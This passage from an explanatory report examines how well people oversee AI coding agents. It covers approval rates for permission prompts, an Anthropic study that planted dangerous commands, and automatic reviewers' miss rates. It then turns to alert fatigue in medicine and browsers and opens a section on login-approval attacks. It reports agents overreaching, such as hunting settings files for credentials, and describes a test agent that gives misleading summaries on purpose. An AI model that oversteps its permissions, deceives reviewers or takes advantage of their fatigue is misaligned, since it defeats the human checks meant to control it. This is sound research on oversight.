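People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct ones, 76% compared with 61%. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty recommendations was similar in both groups, at 24 and 22 points, so the questions made people more willing to accept recommendations in general without much changing their ability to tell good ones from bad. People who had answered questions spent an average of 55.0 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 80.7, and rated their confidence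 at 68.1 out of 100, compared with 61.1. They also felt less need to double-check. They pointed out the error in 30% of the faulty recommendations, compared with 38%, though that difference could be due to chance.

Participants who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat something as settled once they have discussed it and seen their answer reflected in the result. But the recommendations in this group also matched the participants' stated preferences, which could by itself have made them more appealing. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

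Participants never had to live with the apartment or the lock, and people might read more carefully before an agent spends their money. If the effect carries over to real decisions, a coding agent that asks which old drafts to keep and then requests permission to delete the rest could get approval faster because it asked, even if the command also deletes some drafts the user wanted.

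## How often do people stop a bad action?

Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt they answer. Anthropic put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026 and at 97% in August, when it announced automatic review as the new default. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions.

Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through action prompts by reflex and give plans more thought. That may be right, and a plan is easier to read than a shell command. But people also reject plans that would do no harm, such as one that uses the wrong library. The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't show that users became less careful either. Anthropic doesn't explain in either account how it counted, and the agent may have made fewer requests that deserved a refusal.

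### Prompts that never appear

An approval rate covers only the prompts that users see, and many users have chosen to see fewer. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of the people actively using Claude Code in a terminal in June 2026 had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. A rule can be narrow, for instance allowing only a code formatter, but 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts with a program such as `python` or `node`. Anthropic considers these two kinds of broad rule essentially equivalent, because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. If both percentages are shares of all active users, as their total suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows nearly anything.

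The share of users with such self-written rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file permanently allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its safeguards switched off.

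People with rules like these may answer their remaining prompts very carefully, but that won't help them stop commands they have already allowed.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

What matters for safety is the catch rate, the share of harmful or unauthorized requests that the reviewer refuses. Nobody can work it out from the approval rate alone. Suppose a share *b* of all requests is harmful, the reviewer refuses a share *c* of those (the catch rate), and the reviewer also refuses a share *f* of the harmless ones. Then:

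approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *c*)

Anthropic has published the left side. The right side has three unknowns, and very different reviewers can produce the same 97%. For 1,000 requests:

| Harmful requests | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 29 | 97% | 100% |
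| 1 | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 30% |

If 3% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of all requests, and so does someone who refuses 3% at random. The approval rate does limit the share of harmful requests that people could have stopped, as in the last row. If they refuse 30 of 1,000 requests and 100 are harmful, they stopped at most 30 of those 100. But with a 97% approval rate, this limit is below 100% only if more than 3% of requests are harmful, which seems high for everyday coding.

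When harmful requests are rare, the approval rate hardly depends on how many of them people catch. In the invoice study described earlier, Hossain and colleagues found that volunteers with a conventional prompt refused 45% of harmful requests and 8.3% of harmless ones. If only 1% of requests had been harmful, those volunteers would have approved 91.3% overall. If they had approved every harmful request and still refused 8.3% of harmless ones, they would have approved 91.8%, a difference too small to notice in usage statistics.

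OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex has a higher approval rate than Claude Code's users do. Trębacz and colleagues report that it approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox in OpenAI's internal use. In a separate test, though, it refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behavior, such as irreversible deletions or weakened security settings.

The share of a coding agent's requests that are harmful is unknown but probably small. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, a monitor flagged 0.063% of the results as something a reasonable user would strongly object to. That figure counts tasks rather than requests, so it's only a rough guide. Claude Code users refuse 3% of requests, or 30 in every 1,000. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, at least 29 of those 30 refusals are of harmless requests. Users may refuse these just because they want the agent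 to do something else.

To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which requests are harmful. The most direct way is to plant some.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

Anthropic measured how often people stop a dangerous command in the study it published with its August announcement. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study. They used Claude Code in an environment set up for the purpose, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, a permission prompt displayed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor logged the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

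The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that the reviewer had allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
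| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With a sample this large, chance would move the testers' 13.6% by only about two points either way, and it can't explain a split of 800 to six.

Judging by the table, requiring approval from both a person and the automatic reviewer would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused six (5%) of the 116 commands that got past the reviewer, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Six refusals are too few to conclude much from this difference, but there is no sign that people were good at spotting what the reviewer missed.

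### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers had little to lose because the files weren't theirs, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic reports whether they approved the command but not whether they read it, so some may have noticed the danger and not cared. A developer whose own database is at risk would presumably check more carefully.

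Other features of the study probably raised the catch rate. People who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. The command was also clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach often looks like the sensible next step. In its March account, Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching through settings files for other credentials. A person focused on fixing the error might well approve that search.

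Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify making automatic review the default. The vendor recorded the answers, which reduces this concern a little, but the account doesn't list the commands or explain how Anthropic chose them. It also doesn't report how often the testers or the automatic reviewer refused harmless requests. That is a serious gap, because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%.

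In Anthropic's earlier tests, in March, the automatic reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents, or about 40. Unless the reviewer became far stricter by August, it didn't stop 89% of dangerous commands by refusing everything. The developer Simon Willison, writing the day after the August announcement, accepted that constant prompts lead to unsafe approvals, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

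The March tests also included a harder set of cases, which bear on whether a person can add anything. Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions from its own staff's sessions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The reviewer let through about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

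A user knows what they meant by an instruction, which gives them an advantage over any model reading the transcript. The August experiment barely tested that advantage, since anyone could see that the planted commands were dangerous without knowing what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to automatic review is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August result is consistent with this, because most people clicking through a long series of prompts apparently don't review every action carefully.

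The ordinary prompt would work poorly even if the experiment greatly underestimated how careful developers are. If developers working on their own code stopped clearly dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve about six in ten.

### Did the testers get worse over time?

Anthropic also reports that people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize prompts less as they answer more of them.

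The evidence for a decline is weaker than the evidence for a low catch rate. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Comparing them is fair only if the two groups were otherwise alike. Placing the swapped prompt at random would make that much more likely. Anthropic says the swap came "partway through each session" but doesn't say whether its position was random.

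If the swap always came at about the same time, say half an hour in, the testers who had answered 60 prompts by then would be those who clicked fastest, while those who had answered ten would include the ones who stopped to read. The faster group would catch the swap less often even if no one's attention had declined. Even with random placement, only testers who answered many prompts could reach the late positions. Anthropic also doesn't report how many testers were in each group, and 5% of a small group might be a handful of refusals.

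It is still plausible that attention declines, especially given other research on repeated prompts. But the drop from 17% to 5% isn't a reliable measure of how much attention declines over 50 prompts.

### What developers say they do

Developers describe themselves as more careful than they appear from these numbers. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, just under half said they read requests carefully, and 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. If half of Anthropic's testers had read the swapped prompt carefully and refused it, the catch rate would have been near 50%.

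The gap may exist because the testers were less careful than working developers, or because developers overrate themselves. Volunteers recruited through professional contacts, social media and online forums about agents may also take more interest in permissions than most users do.

Admissions of carelessness are more informative, since people have less reason to exaggerate them. Of the respondents, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they have become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the second figure is probably too low. One interviewee was quite concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing that the requests were all similar. Another said that with a deadline three hours away, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. A third complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using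 an agent to go faster.

However, most of the same people said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights on the machine (56.1%), and 23.4% said they would never allow it to delete anything. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete the entire C drive, asks it to explain deletion requests. If a deletion is justified, they prefer to do it themselves.

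Developers seem to scrutinize the few requests that alarm them and approve the rest with little thought. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, and it would stop a request to delete the C drive. But it works only if the dangerous request looks different from the others and the developer looks at it long enough to notice.

Many people also rely on checks other than the prompt. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 50.5% set limits in advance. Someone who works this way may approve prompts quickly because they expect to fix mistakes later. That makes sense for edits to source code, which version control can undo, but it doesn't help with a leaked password.

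### Catch rates in other settings

Hossain's volunteers caught 45% of harmful requests with a conventional prompt, more than three times the testers' 13.6%. The volunteers' job was much easier in some ways, because half of the requests were harmful and they had no other work to do. The testers had coding work to finish and one dangerous command to find among prompts that gave them no reason to expect it, which is closer to daily use. But many of Hossain's harmful requests depended on something that had happened earlier, which makes them harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command.

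*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared permission designs. According to Salerno and colleagues, people supervising a simulated assistant in that study explicitly approved most of the overreach.

People also miss a lot when they examine finished work at their own pace. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a stated requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result, or 39%. They handed over the other 43, and in 34 of those cases rated their confidence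 that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Results varied widely around the average. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in a billing task but only 8% in another. A catch rate therefore depends on the problems as much as on the people looking for them, which is another reason to want the list of commands from Anthropic's experiment.

Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many they fixed. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, partly because fixing a defect takes time after finding it.

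Participants also improved after seeing how their first three solutions turned out, fixing 51.4% of silent defects in the second half compared with 27.8% in the first. Practice could explain some of the improvement. Someone who approves commands all day rarely gets such feedback, because an approved mistake may go unnoticed for weeks or indefinitely.

Experts don't always judge independently either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyze data with a coding agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The specialists went along with the agent on 86% of the decisions, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Because neither option was wrong, this doesn't measure how often experts catch a bad action, but an expert who usually adopts the agent's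 preference provides little independent review.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied how people supervise a browsing agent. Dark patterns are website designs that steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a consent box that is already ticked. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did the tasks on eight of the sites themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the tasks on the other eight. They could pause the recordings. Letting a recording play on counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as an objection.

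Tang and colleagues write that people fell for fewer of the designs in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but their table shows an improvement in ten tasks, no change in four and a worse result in two.

Operator may deserve more of the credit than its supervisors. When the researchers had tested it alone, it avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On the 11 that it could handle, supervised runs succeeded between 91% and 100% of the time. The five where it had stopped to ask are a better test of the human, and there the results were much more mixed:

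| Manipulative design | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded consent question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional registration made to look compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each percentage comes from about a dozen people, so the exact values are unreliable. On four of the five tasks, supervisors did better than people working alone, but on three they let the manipulation through at least half the time. In the registration task, participants often accepted the demand for an account because so many real websites require one.

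People often stopped the task because Operator did something they hadn't expected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and not because they had noticed the manipulation. This protected them, but stopping for that reason would also interrupt many harmless tasks. The study can't show how many, because every website in it contained a manipulation.

Supervisors noticed slightly less manipulation than when they worked alone, reporting nothing manipulative in 66% of tasks compared with 59%. Several had looked only at the item Operator picked. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." The recording also kept playing unless someone objected, which is a weaker check than a prompt that waits for approval, so requiring approval might have worked better.

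### Missing replications

No outside group appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiment. A pilot study presented at DEF CON 34, a hacker convention, addresses some of the same questions with high school computer science students. *Stop Pressing 1*, by Sabri, describes an agent that misbehaves on purpose, for example by changing a hidden setting, swapping one action for another or giving a misleading summary. The study counts how often students catch the misbehavior and how often they flag a request that has nothing wrong with it. Anthropic's account does not include the second figure.

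Sabri compares an ordinary confirmation prompt with two alternatives. In one, the student must type a prediction of what the agent is about to do before approving, and Sabri checks the prediction against what the agent does rather than against the agent's description. In the other, the agent writes the verification question, so that Sabri can test whether a compromised agent could use it to mislead the reviewer. The published abstracts give no results.

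## Why do people stop reading repeated warnings?

People seem to check an agent's requests less closely as they see more prompts, although the evidence from coding sessions is limited. Doctors and web users have dealt with similar interruptions for much longer, and research on them suggests three reasons warnings lose their effect.

One reason is habituation, in which a response weakens as a stimulus repeats without consequence. It happens without a decision, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. Another is workload, since someone who could judge any single warning may not have the time or concentration to judge thirty while doing something else. The last is that most warnings are false alarms, so people sensibly stop spending time on them.

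All three predict that people will approve more as warnings accumulate, so a falling catch rate doesn't favor any of them. They differ in what else should matter:

| Explanation | What should make people read less | What should make them read again |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Many warnings that look alike | A break, or a warning that looks different |
| Workload | More warnings at once, or harder work around them | Fewer warnings or easier work, even if the warnings look the same |
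| False alarms | Few warnings that turn out to matter | More accurate warnings, or more to lose |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and false alarms worsen the other two problems by adding repetition and work. The remedies differ, however. A new design might overcome habituation, but it would do little for someone who has correctly concluded that the prompts are nearly always harmless.

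### The cost of reading every prompt

Suppose one prompt in 500 is dangerous and reading a prompt takes ten seconds. Someone who reads them all spends 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, for each dangerous prompt they find. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the dangerous action would cost. In general, reading pays when

*b* × *c* × *L* > *t*

where *b* is again the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* is now the chance that a person who reads a dangerous prompt refuses it, *L* is the time the damage would cost, and *t* is the time it takes to read one prompt. With the numbers above and a reader who never misses, *L* has to exceed 83 minutes. A deleted build folder that takes five minutes to recompile doesn't come close. The only copy of a client's records easily does.

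So a person who skims may be making a reasonable choice, but with poor information. Nobody tells them *b*, so they have to estimate it from experience. If one prompt in 500 is dangerous, about two people in three will not have seen a dangerous one after 200 prompts, and they could easily conclude that there aren't any. Someone who approved a dangerous prompt may never find out. *L* is just as hard to estimate, because a long run of minor mistakes is little evidence of how much harm a rare serious one would do. The loss may also fall on an employer or a customer, while the person at the keyboard spends the time reading.

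People can also read selectively. If someone dismisses 450 of the 500 prompts as routine after a one-second glance and reads the other 50 properly, the total time falls to 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The developers in Salerno's survey said they do something like this, looking harder at deletions and requests for higher privileges. Reading this way saves time safely only if the dangerous prompt is among the 50.

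### Rare targets are easier to miss

The calculation also treats *c* as constant, but research on visual search suggests that it varies with how rare dangerous prompts are. In a visual search, people look for a target in a picture, as airport screeners look for knives in X-rays of luggage. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a larger share of targets when few pictures contain one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

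A likely reason is that searchers adjust to how often they find something. If half of all bags contain a knife, a screener who has found nothing has good reason to look again. If only one bag in 500 does, any given bag almost certainly has no knife, so screeners give up sooner and need stronger evidence to raise an alarm. If rarity cut a reader's chance of recognizing a dangerous prompt to one half, the reading time needed to find one would double to 167 minutes.

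The effect differs from habituation because it can occur even when every picture is new. It also differs from a decision not to read, because the searchers are looking. When dangerous commands are rare, fewer people can end up reading the prompts, and those who do can become worse at judging them. It is unclear how strongly the effect applies to permission prompts, since a prompt is a short text rather than a cluttered picture, and a dangerous command can take many forms, whereas a screener knows what a knife looks like.

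### Drug alerts and reminders

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may interrupt with an alert, such as a warning that the drug interacts badly with another one the patient takes. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a systematic review that found clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts.

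An override rate has the same weakness as an approval rate, because many overrides are correct. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40%. The researchers then picked eight overrides at random from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode the most alerts, and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of harms such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The large share of appropriate overrides fits the false-alarm explanation, but if these prescribers had learned that alerts rarely matter, they applied that lesson too widely.

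Ancker and colleagues tried to distinguish the effects of workload from those of habituation, which they call desensitization. They analyzed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013, including nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccine that was due, and 326,000 drug alerts. The clinicians accepted under 1% of the drug alerts, so most of the informative results concern the reminders. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of those.

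Each additional reminder clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (for example, 14% instead of 20%). Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference.

The researchers tracked six newly introduced reminders to look for habituation, which should make clinicians' acceptance start high and then fall. Only one reminder, for flu vaccination in older patients, showed this pattern. A more ordinary explanation for that decline is that many patients have already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season.

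This is weak evidence against habituation. Six reminders are not many, and a new reminder has the same format as the thousands a clinician has already seen, so clinicians could have become habituated to the format long before. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that such heavy exposure may have hidden an effect. They also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

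When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its later appearances for the same patient that year. When they accepted it the first time, they overrode 51.9%. These data also suggest that a repeated reminder often concerns a decision the clinician has already made, so overriding it again doesn't necessarily mean they have stopped paying attention.

At one hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. Ancker and colleagues count this as support for the overload explanation, but the rate could have fallen even if pharmacists responded to the remaining alerts as before. If they originally overrode 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%.

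Newer equipment hasn't solved the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on sensors that patients wear in hospital, found 48 studies that examined alerts. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Frequent false alarms led some staff to ignore alarms, including ones that could signal a patient getting worse, and some deliberately switched them off.

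People may also dismiss a warning because it appears while they are trying to do something else. In interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record. One said, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". The alert might have been correct and important, but it concerned a different task.

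### A trial that counted outcomes

Most research on alerts measures whether clinicians accept them, but a trial published in the *BMJ* in 2021 measured whether an alert for acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function, helped patients. Software at six hospitals identified 6,030 adults with the condition and randomly assigned each to an alert or to usual care without one (*Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients*, 2020).

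The alerts made little difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had become worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% in the other group, according to the NHS's *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*. The relative risk was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.13, so the results are compatible with a small benefit or a modest harm.

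Physician's Weekly reports that clinicians ordered somewhat more tests and recorded the diagnosis more often, so they hadn't simply ignored the alerts. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those without alerts. A difference in one part of a trial can arise by chance, so it would be rash to conclude that the alerts caused the additional deaths. A study that only counted clicks would not have shown the difference.

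Later studies had similar results. In a randomized trial with 2,208 patients, a kidney alert changed care without improving outcomes (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*). Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024, *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, though acute kidney injury was less likely to progress where hospitals used alerts.

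An alert can help only if the person who heeds it can then do something useful. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, tested a narrower kind of alert, for patients who had a kidney injury and were taking a drug that could make it worse. Doctors could respond by stopping the drug. Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reported from the conference where the researchers presented their results that more doctors did so with the alert and that one subgroup of patients did better. This is a modest success, and the subgroup benefit needs confirmation.

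For an agent's confirmation prompt, the equivalent outcome is the number of deleted files or leaked passwords, not the number of refusals.

### Browser warnings that people heed

Research on web browsers contains the best evidence that people don't click through everything. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used anonymous usage data from Chrome and Firefox to record what people did after more than 25 million real security warnings. They counted how often people continued to the site anyway:

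| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two kinds of warning were almost always correct. A certificate warning can mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, but it also appears when a site's owner has set up the server badly, and the browser usually can't tell which. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which bad setup triggered false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites. In both browsers, people heeded the first two kinds far more often than certificate warnings, as the false-alarm explanation predicts.

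Chrome users ignored certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox users, a gap that the warnings' accuracy can't explain. The warnings had different designs, and repeat visits also counted differently. Firefox remembered a site the user had chosen to trust, while Chrome warned again at every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. That person ignores nine warnings out of ten (90%) in Chrome but one out of two (50%) in Firefox, with the same behavior. Claude Code's "don't ask again" option should lower its approval rate in the same way, since it removes prompts the user would have approved.

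Akhawe and Felt also looked for signs of fatigue within Chrome's certificate warnings. The most common type appears when the browser doesn't recognize the organization that issued the certificate. It made up 56% of the warnings, and people ignored it 81.8% of the time. Warnings about expired certificates made up 17.6%, and people ignored those 57.4% of the time. People clicked through about half of the most common warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

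Habituation would produce this pattern, but so would sound reasoning by users, and the field data don't show which is responsible. A site with an unrecognized certificate normally has one at every visit, so a regular visitor expects the warning and has reason to think it harmless. An expired certificate is a change at a site that used to work, so the visitor has reason to look more closely.

Requiring more clicks to dismiss a warning didn't seem to make people more likely to heed it. Chrome's warning about harmful software took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users dismissed theirs more often. Of the Firefox users who had made the first two clicks past a certificate warning, 84% also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, then make the remaining clicks to carry out that decision.

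### Does a warning that changes its look keep people's attention?

Habits formed on one kind of message can carry over to another that resembles it. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent request. The more a version resembled a software license agreement, the more often people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that made the choice sound voluntary lowered acceptance. They concluded that years of license agreements, which people have to accept to use a program, had trained them to agree on sight. If so, people may treat even a new agent's first prompt as they treat familiar ones.

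Brain scans can measure habituation more directly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found a sharp drop in activity in the brain's visual processing areas the second time a person saw a warning. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements while they looked at images of security warnings. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the others changed, for example by gaining a symbol, turning red or shaking as they appeared.

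Brain activity and eye movements both declined with repetition. People's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on an image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to cancel the decline. The decline was slower for the warnings that changed.

Recognizing a familiar sign quickly is sensible, because a person learns nothing by rereading it. The danger arises when the wording changes and the reader doesn't notice. So Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment that measured what people did. For three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to install and rate three apps each weekday from an app store the researchers had built. Before each installation, a warning listed the app's permissions. The researchers had told the students to reject any app with one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their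 photos, and the students had passed a quiz on those four.

At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, that rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in color, layout or animation.

This experiment separates the explanations better than most. The workload was light, averaging fewer than five warnings a day, and risky warnings were common, at 37% of the total. However, nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the danger wasn't real. Vance and colleagues raise this possibility and note that it applied equally to both groups. The 21-point gap between the groups must therefore come from how the warnings looked. The 11-point fall among students with changing warnings could have several causes, including a growing belief that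 the apps were harmless.

Three weeks is also short. A user who sees a different color every day for a year might get used to that too.

### Attention when there is something to lose

If people partly choose to ignore warnings, raising the stakes should change how often they do. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, tested this with paid online workers. They began by repeating an older experiment in which people dismiss a series of pop-ups as fast as they can by clicking "yes", until one tells them to click "no" to finish early. The share of people who followed the new instruction the first time it appeared was 28% after one routine pop-up, 22% after three and 15% after twenty. The median time spent on the last routine pop-up fell from 9.3 seconds to 2.0.

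When people had to drag the cursor across the message before they could click "yes", more of them noticed the change, but the share who noticed still fell from 55% after one pop-up to 37% after twenty. Repetition is only part of the reason, because most people with the ordinary pop-up missed the instruction after seeing just one. Their task was fast and dull, and the message didn't seem to be part of it.

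In a second experiment, with 1,236 people, each pop-up offered to show a message and named its signer. Participants were supposed to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and decline those signed "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost everything they had earned if they accepted a message signed "Unknown". Others had no money at stake.

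Twenty routine pop-ups raised the rate of wrong acceptances by an estimated 16 percentage points compared with one. A bonus of 2.5 cents lowered it by 12 points, and a bonus of 10 cents by 14. A few cents offset most of the effect of repetition, which suggests that inattention is not purely a reflex. People who had more to lose at their first mistake also tended to do better afterwards, though the correlation was weak (0.13).

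Participants in this experiment saw their losses immediately and clearly, whereas the damage from an approved command is often delayed or hard to notice. They could also decline a message without penalty, and their only task was to check signatures. These conditions should have made them more careful than they would be with an agent.

### Which findings apply to agent prompts?

An agent's prompts vary more than most warnings do, because each displays a particular command or file, but the experiments give little reason to expect this variation to keep people reading. In the app store study, the list of permissions changed from app to app, and students shown a fixed design still became much worse at rejecting the risky ones. Changing the text helps only people who are still reading it. An unusually long or strange command might stand out anyway, but an ordinary one like `python3 setup.py` wouldn't.

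The success of browser warnings about harmful software probably doesn't carry over to permission prompts. A browser shows those warnings when it has specific evidence against a site, whereas an ordinary permission prompt appears because an action belongs to a category, such as shell commands, most of which are harmless. The prompt gives the person no reason to think that this command is worse than the last fifty. It is closer to a certificate warning, and possibly less informative. People would have more reason to read a prompt that appeared only when something looked wrong.

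The findings on repeated reminders should apply more directly, since agents often ask for the same thing many times in a session. Users usually give the fifth request to run the same tests the same answer as the first. Agent prompts also come much faster than the warnings in the app store study. Students in that study saw about 71 warnings each over three weeks, whereas some users in Zhong's collection of incident reports described hundreds of prompts in a single session, with no overnight break.

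None of these studies covers how delegation changes the situation. Someone who sees a browser warning chose the site and knows why they wanted it, but someone who has handed a job to an agent may have turned to other work. A prompt about step 14 then makes them reconstruct what the agent was doing before they can judge the request, so ten seconds is a low estimate of the reading time. Refusing can also stall the job they wanted to be rid of, while a web user can often just go to another site.

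In all these studies, software or a patient's condition also determined how often prompts appeared. None of the studies included an adversary who could keep sending prompts until somebody said yes, as attackers have done with login approvals.

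## What happened when attackers exploited login approval requests?

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, so a thief who has only the password can't log in. In the push version, the owner enters a username and password, the login service sends a notification to an app on the owner's phone, and the owner taps "Approve" or "Deny". The login can't go through until someone approves it, as with an enforced gate.

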